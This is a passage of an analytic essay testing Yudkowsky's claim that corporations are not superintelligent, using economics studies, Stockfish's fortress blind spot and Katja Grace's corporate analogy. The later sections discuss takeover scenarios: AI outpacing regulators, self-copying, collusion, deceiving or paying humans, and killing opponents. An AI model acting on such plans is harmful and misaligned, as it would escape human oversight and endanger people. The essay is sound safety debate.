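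Kim and Navarrete (2026), in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?*, found that the extent of uniform pricing also varies between products, even within one category of food. An outsider could have told these chains years ago to vary their prices more, but it isn't clear that this would have been good advice.

### Share prices after a chief executive leaves

Yudkowsky's own example is a company whose share price jumps when it finally dismisses a bad chief executive. Studies of such announcements have had conflicting results. *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance* (Huson, Malatesta and Parrino, 2002) found that when companies announced a change of chief executive, their share prices rose, on average, by more than the general market would explain. Their profits had worsened relative to other firms' before the change and improved after it. But the study averaged over all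 kinds of departure, and profits are likely to recover somewhat after a bad spell whoever is in charge.

John's *Voluntary or Forced CEO Turnover?* looked at dismissals separately and found that the share price tends to fall, especially when investors know much less about the company than insiders do. CXO Advisory, an investment research website, summarizes a study of French companies from 1988 to 1992 in which forced resignations raised the price by only 0.5%. The rise was more than 2% when the company dismissed someone for poor performance and hired an outsider. Prices had already risen by about 6% in the month before the announcement.

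A small rise can hide a large mistake. Suppose a share would be worth $100 under a good chief executive and $90 under the present one, and traders put the chance of a dismissal at *p*. The price is then

90 + 10*p*,

and a dismissal raises it by 10(1 − *p*). If traders were already 80% sure, the price goes up by only $2, although the bad executive was costing $10 a share. A dismissal can also tell investors that the business is in worse shape than they thought, and then the price may fall even though the board was right to act. So the falls that John found do not refute Yudkowsky, but they do make his example weaker evidence than he suggests. Even a clear rise doesn't prove that the board was slow, because the directors may have only just learned how bad things were.

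Boards may also respond to poor performance more often than researchers once believed. In *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen (2020) note that earlier studies found that dismissals were rare and many poor performers kept their jobs. They instead counted every departure that would not have happened if the company had done well, whether or not anyone called it a dismissal, and estimate that poor performance causes 38% to 55% of CEO departures. A board may also have good reasons to wait, since a bad year can be bad luck and a search for a successor is costly and uncertain.

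### Why competition leaves visible errors in place

A reader of Arbital questioned how companies could remain inefficient, since one that found a way to become efficient should eventually outcompete all the others.

Investors can correct a share price more easily than a company's decisions. Anyone who thinks a share they own is overpriced can sell it, and the selling pushes the price down until the error is gone. Correcting a company's decision requires control over the company. Suppose a firm is worth $10 billion and would be worth $11 billion under a different chief executive. An investor who owns 1% of the shares and persuades the board to make the change gains $10 million but has to pay for the whole campaign. The other shareholders gain $990 million without paying anything. Buying the entire firm doesn't easily solve this problem, because shareholders who expect the improvement will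 want a price that already includes most of it.

A better-run rival could take the firm's customers instead, but this can be very slow. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the badly managed firms in the Indian trial had survived competition because limits on managers' time kept other firms from expanding to replace them. Nine years later, they found that many good practices had spread between plants of the same firm, but few had spread from one firm to another. If most retail chains have the same pricing habit, none of them loses customers to a rival because of it.

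The people closest to a mistake may have little reason to point it out. An employee who says a project will fail gets no share of the money saved and may annoy the manager who decides on promotions. An anonymous betting market could get around this, but the manager can close it. Consultants get paid for finding mistakes, but first they have to convince an owner who can't yet see the benefit.

### When AI does the work

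All of these studies looked at companies whose work was done by people. Yudkowsky's argument relies on that too, since he attributes most of a company's limits to its human members. This premise becomes weaker as AI does more of a company's work, because the company can run many copies of an AI system at once, have them work faster than any employee, and replace them all when a better model comes out.

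So far, AI has raised productivity much less for whole products than for single tasks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code, and find customers.

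The formula for partly serial work gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Treat the 180% increase as coding that goes 2.8 times as fast, and let *c* be the share of the work behind a release that consists of coding. Releases then rise by 30% if

1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/2.8) = 1.3,

which makes *c* about 0.36. On that assumption, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. The calculation is crude, because more coding activity is not the same as faster coding and 180% is the top of the range. The ceiling also lasts only as long as people do the rest of the work at their old pace. If AI takes over the reviewing, testing and planning as well, it disappears.

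More capable workers would not necessarily stop a company from making predictable mistakes. The managers who closed their prediction markets already had good forecasts and chose to ignore them, and they could do the same with an AI's advice. Yudkowsky's premise could therefore still hold for a company advised by AI, but only while humans make the final decisions. If a superintelligent AI ran the whole company, outsiders could foresee the company's mistakes no better than the AI's own.

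## Does the conclusion follow, and does it answer the comparison?

Even if outsiders can often foresee a company's mistakes, concluding that the company isn't a superintelligence requires another premise, that outsiders can't often foresee a superintelligence's mistakes. The rule in Arbital's article on efficiency, that an agent efficient in every domain is almost surely superintelligent, doesn't supply this premise, because it allows an inefficient agent to be superintelligent too.

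### Would every superintelligence be efficient?

The argument needs the converse, that every superintelligence is efficient. In Arbital's *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky asserts that the word should almost always imply efficiency relative to every human and human group. His definition there makes this easier to believe, because it requires a superintelligence to beat all humans by a significant margin in *all* cognitive domains, or at least to play perfectly where nobody can do better, as in tic-tac-toe. Bostrom's definition requires superiority only in *virtually* all domains of interest, so a mind could satisfy it even if people could predict its mistakes in a few domains.

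A reader's proof under the efficiency article assumes that an AI corrects every bias it knows about, and that a superintelligence is better than humans at predicting the errors left in its own estimates.

The assumption about predicting errors is too weak for the proof. Someone can be better at a task overall and still fail in particular cases. An experienced editor catches more of her own slips than a beginner would, but the beginner will catch some that she missed. The proof requires a superintelligence that foresees *every* error that any human could foresee, which is nearly its conclusion. Yudkowsky acknowledges that an efficient agent must be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that humans or their institutions use, and to search at least as wide a range of strategies as they can.

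The assumption about correcting biases leaves out the time and computing power that corrections take. An agent with limited amounts of both may sensibly leave a small bias alone.

An AI's estimates can be much more accurate than a person's without being efficient. Suppose the AI's estimates are 1 unit too high on average, with a random error whose standard deviation is also 1. The person's estimates have no bias, but their random error has a standard deviation of 10. The AI's mean squared error is 1² + 1² = 2 and the person's is 10² = 100, so the AI is fifty times better by this measure. But E(*a* − *q*) is 1, not 0, and anyone who knows about the bias can subtract 1 from the AI's estimates and halve their mean squared error. An AI that got regular feedback would soon notice such a simple bias, but it might not notice one that appeared only in rare situations.

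Private information creates another exception. A poker player knows his own cards, so he can predict the direction of some of an AI opponent's errors, however clever it is. Yudkowsky seems to allow for this when he compares outguessing a superintelligence to predicting a 20% rise in Microsoft's share price six months ahead without private information.

The proof also covers only beliefs. A similar proof for strategies would have to assume that a superintelligence thinks of every plan any human could think of and recognizes how good each one is.

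Yudkowsky can keep his conclusion if he replaces the strict converse with a weaker premise, that a superintelligence would rarely make large, foreseeable mistakes in matters central to its goals. Running the business is central to a company's goals, and the consultants in the Indian textile trial could identify costly management mistakes in advance. There is less evidence of such mistakes at the giant firms people usually have in mind.

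### A chess program with visible weaknesses

Chess programs show that superhuman ability doesn't require strict efficiency. A post on LessWrong, *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, describes a fortress, a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but can do nothing with them. Black only has to keep moving his king, so even a beginner can see that it is a draw. The chess program Stockfish evaluates the position as clearly winning for White. It relies on searching many moves ahead, and it detects the draw only when the search reaches the rule that allows one after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Leela Chess Zero, a program based on a neural network, does no better on these positions.

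Stockfish nevertheless has a rating of about 3700, while the human record is 2882. By the usual formula, a player at the human record could expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(818/400)) ≈ 0.009

points per game against it, or less than one point in a hundred games.

A beginner can predict the direction of Stockfish's error in a fortress, so the program is not epistemically efficient there. The error often doesn't affect the result, because the game will be drawn whatever White plays. It matters when a program plays into a fortress because it wrongly evaluates the position as a win. The post's author once checked a puzzle with an engine and found that the line it recommended led only to a fortress draw.

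A commenter explained that methods for detecting fortresses exist, but Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it passes a series of games between versions of the program, and fortress detection has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. So a known bias can survive because correcting it isn't worthwhile. The developers made that choice here, since Stockfish can't examine its own habits. A general superintelligence could read about fortresses and adjust its judgement, so the example doesn't prove that such a mind would have lasting blind spots.

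Yudkowsky's remarks on chess programs are hard to reconcile. In the efficiency article he wrote that programs far stronger than any human could still make real mistakes that people noticed, so he treated superhuman play and efficiency as different things. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* also lists them as separate levels of ability. But in a comment under the efficiency article he wrote that an AI that isn't efficient at chess must not be able to play superhuman chess. Stockfish is a counterexample if "efficient" is meant strictly. He also told ordinary players that a program would make no mistake they could understand as one, but fortresses are an exception.

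The Stockfish post concludes that an AI could do worse than people on some kinds of puzzle and still be able to take over the world. This warning about AI also weakens Yudkowsky's argument about corporations. If something can be far above human level and still make errors that a beginner can see, a company's visible errors do not prove that it is not superhuman. His other argument, that a company does little better than its best member on tasks that can't be divided, does not rely on efficiency, so it avoids this problem.

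### The exchange under the efficiency article

A commenter on Arbital made a broader objection. Being efficient relative to someone means roughly being smarter than that person in every way, whereas most discussions of AI concern systems that are smarter in some ways. The critic saw no sudden change in the safety problem, or in an AI's economic value, when the AI becomes smarter in every way. The critic concluded that efficiency is enough to produce many interesting effects, but that almost none of them require it. Only the difficulty for humans of doing anything useful changes at that point, in the critic's view, and people who talk about corporations aren't talking about that.

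The critic accepted that a corporation might not be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, but thought this had little bearing on how people use the comparison. To the critic, Yudkowsky seemed to be arguing about a word and missing an opportunity to explain the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI goals that people would endorse. The critic thought that people reason better about AI when they picture an "idealized corporation" than when they picture an idealized human, although neither picture is great. The critic also argued that organizations have their own alignment problem, and that many solutions for AI would work for them too. The critic thought the problem was much more important for AI, but would have thought so even if corporations were efficient.

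Yudkowsky defended the concept on four grounds.

1. Efficiency is an extremely plausible thing to expect from a mind with enough raw cognitive power.
2. It provides a short reply to anyone who predicts that a powerful AI will follow a plan that a human can already improve on.
3. It has understandable precedents in market prices and in game-playing programs.
4. It helps to distinguish important superintelligences from much weaker things, such as corporations, that people are tempted to treat as equally worrying.

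He also conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires.

The first three points explain why the concept is useful, which the critic had not really disputed. Only the fourth concerns corporations, and it doesn't answer the objection. Efficiency may well distinguish superintelligences from corporations, but the critic objected that the danger doesn't begin with efficiency. Yudkowsky comes close to agreeing in Arbital's article on superintelligence, where he writes that most alignment problems should first appear before an AI is fully superintelligent. A commenter on Arbital's article about advanced agents adds that he often describes these problems as hard specifically for agents that are *not* yet efficient, especially at predicting human behaviour.

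His argument also doesn't refute the suggestion that one solution might serve both AI and companies. The post *AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment* goes further and proposes trying out alignment methods on corporations, which it calls a very weak form of superintelligence, while accepting that an AI would probably think much faster. A good method should at least keep a company from drifting away from its original values. Trying this doesn't require believing that corporations are highly intelligent. But a method that works by paying employees or threatening them with prison might not work on a machine.

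Chiang's complaint that companies lack insight survives too, since evidence that they also make foreseeable business mistakes does not answer it.

### Grace's demand for a stated difference

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), the researcher Katja Grace (2022) used the comparison to argue against the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. She summarized that argument in three steps.

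1. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals.
2. The outcomes they want will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe.
3. Such systems could take control of the future, so the future will probably be very bad.

Grace then applied the same argument to corporations instead of AI systems. Companies pursue goals because doing so is profitable. A company that maximizes revenue may do well for a time, then gain enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. Nobody can reliably give a company exactly the goals people would want it to have. It would then follow, by the third step, that corporations are on course to ruin the future. Grace thought these worries pointed to real problems, but not ones that people generally regard as existential threats. An argument that leads to this conclusion about corporations seems to prove too much.

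Grace did not infer that AI is safe. She thought existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. She also foresaw the obvious replies that corporations consist of humans who can rein them in, that they are not smart enough, or that they are not coherent enough. If one of these is the real reason, she wrote, the argument about AI has to include it, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

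*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a 2024 list from AI Impacts, whose blog had published Grace's post, repeats the demand. One reader replied with only a link to Yudkowsky's article on corporations. The article's point about efficiency can't answer Grace, because the argument she examined concerns AI systems only somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and people might still be able to foresee some of those systems' mistakes.

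Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied on Twitter that humans can't "stack into superintelligent corps". He added that if they could, he would want someone to give those corporations human values too. So he accepted that the argument would apply to corporations if they were clever enough, and his reply depended on the fact that they aren't.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022) gave a fuller answer in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They wrote that corporations achieve more than individuals but have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. Each corporation contains relatively few people, who only partly share its goals and lose a great deal through poor coordination. Jenner and Treutlein also changed the argument about AI, as Grace had asked. They argued that people will keep building more capable systems until some can overpower humanity, and did not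 rely on systems slightly above human level. This adds a premise about growth that does not hold for groups of humans.

Small numbers are only part of the explanation, since the conquest of the Inca Empire began with just 168 Spanish soldiers. A commenter on the reply by Jenner and Treutlein raised this case but thought coordination usually matters more. A modern soldier has far better weapons than those Spaniards and still can't seize a small city alone, and people who plan a coup have trouble trusting one another. The commenter thought the outcome with AI would depend on whether AI systems collude by default. They might, especially if they are copies of one another, but coordinating in secret is hard, and people could use some AI systems to watch others.

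Other readers denied that corporations are a reassuring precedent. One pointed out that companies are doing the most to advance AI, so any existential risk from AI is partly a risk from corporations. Another, commenting on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, argued that some corporations could threaten human survival if nobody kept them in check. This commenter doubted that the same checks would work on AI, because governments already struggle to tax multinational companies that can afford teams of accountants, and an AI could put far more intelligence into finding loopholes.

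One reply to Grace argued that she had chosen the wrong organizations. The largest risks should come from the most powerful ones, and the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company. Governments have built large nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times, and some have seized great power and brought disaster on many people. But no government has ever ruled everyone, and none seems likely to last forever. The writer imagined a planet with no organization larger than a family, whose people ask Earth whether larger ones are safe. It would be a mistake to tell them only about corporations. The writer thought it unclear whether the record of governments supports or undermines the case for AI risk, but that record does make Grace's comparison less comforting.

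### Differences that do not depend on efficiency

Yudkowsky's Arbital article on corporations contains a better answer to Grace than the argument from efficiency. It lists ways a paperclip maximizer might differ from a company, and none of them requires that the machine never make a foreseeable mistake.

| Difference | What the machine might do | What limits a corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Think and act before people can react | Its staff think at human speed |
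| Size of a single mind | Run one very large brain with fast internal connections | Its staff have separate brains and must explain things to one another in words |
| Copying | Add perfectly cooperative copies of itself as it gets more computing power | Each new employee has interests of their own |
| Self-improvement | Rewrite its own basic algorithms | It can't redesign human brains |
| Lead over rivals | Turn a short head start into a large one | Its rivals think as fast as it does |
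| Inventions and tactics | Develop nanotechnology, manipulate people, or use tactics no human has imagined | It depends on what people can invent |
| Motive | Kill everyone who might oppose it | Its staff would balk |

These differences can reinforce one another. If the closest rival project is two months behind and the leading AI thinks a thousand times faster than a person, it gets the equivalent of about 167 years of thinking before the rival catches up. New technology could then free it from the need to cooperate. A company has to keep its bargains because it will deal with the same partners again, but an AI that could take its opponents apart and use their atoms would not need partners. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* argues more briefly that an AI might think many exceptional thoughts quickly.

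A difference between companies and AI systems answers Grace only if it explains why companies with bad goals have not taken over and is likely to hold for the AI systems people will build. The motive in the last row doesn't help, because the second step of the argument still has to establish whether AI systems would want such outcomes. Inventions and tactics beyond human reach would explain a great deal, but relying on them assumes an AI already far above human level.

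Self-improvement could get an AI to that level, but Grace disputed how fast this would happen. She wrote in 2022 that feedback loops can run at very different speeds, and that technology has long helped to improve technology without an explosion. The size of the lead in the table also depends on this unknown speed. She also argued that AI systems that were together slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million present-day civilizations probably could.

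The point about speed is a more direct reply to her. Miles attributed much of society's control over companies to their slowness, and an AI could be faster than the people who regulate it even if it were no wiser. This reply is weaker if the regulators have equally fast AI systems that they can trust.

An AI's ability to copy itself answers her argument if the copies work together, because they would then avoid the conflicts of interest and poor coordination that Jenner and Treutlein say hold companies back. Yudkowsky assumes the copies would cooperate perfectly, but two copies could become rivals if each cared only about its own survival.

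Yudkowsky doesn't list independence from human staff separately, but it may matter most. A company can't carry out a plan to kill everyone, because it needs employees for every step and they would refuse, resign or call the police. This dependence limits the harm that even a very badly run or very greedy company can do, and it has nothing to do with the company's intelligence. An AI would lack this limit only if it could do without people, or could pay or deceive enough of them. As long as it needs humans to run power stations and make computer chips, it remains partly limited in the way a company is.

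An AI could act quickly, copy itself and work independently without being much cleverer than a person. These abilities can therefore repair the argument that Grace criticized without a proof that AI will become superintelligent. The argument's third step would then be that AI systems with bad goals could take control because they can act faster than people can respond, multiply without losing their common purpose, and carry out their plans without human help. A corporation staffed by AI might be able to do all three, although one staffed by humans can do none of them.
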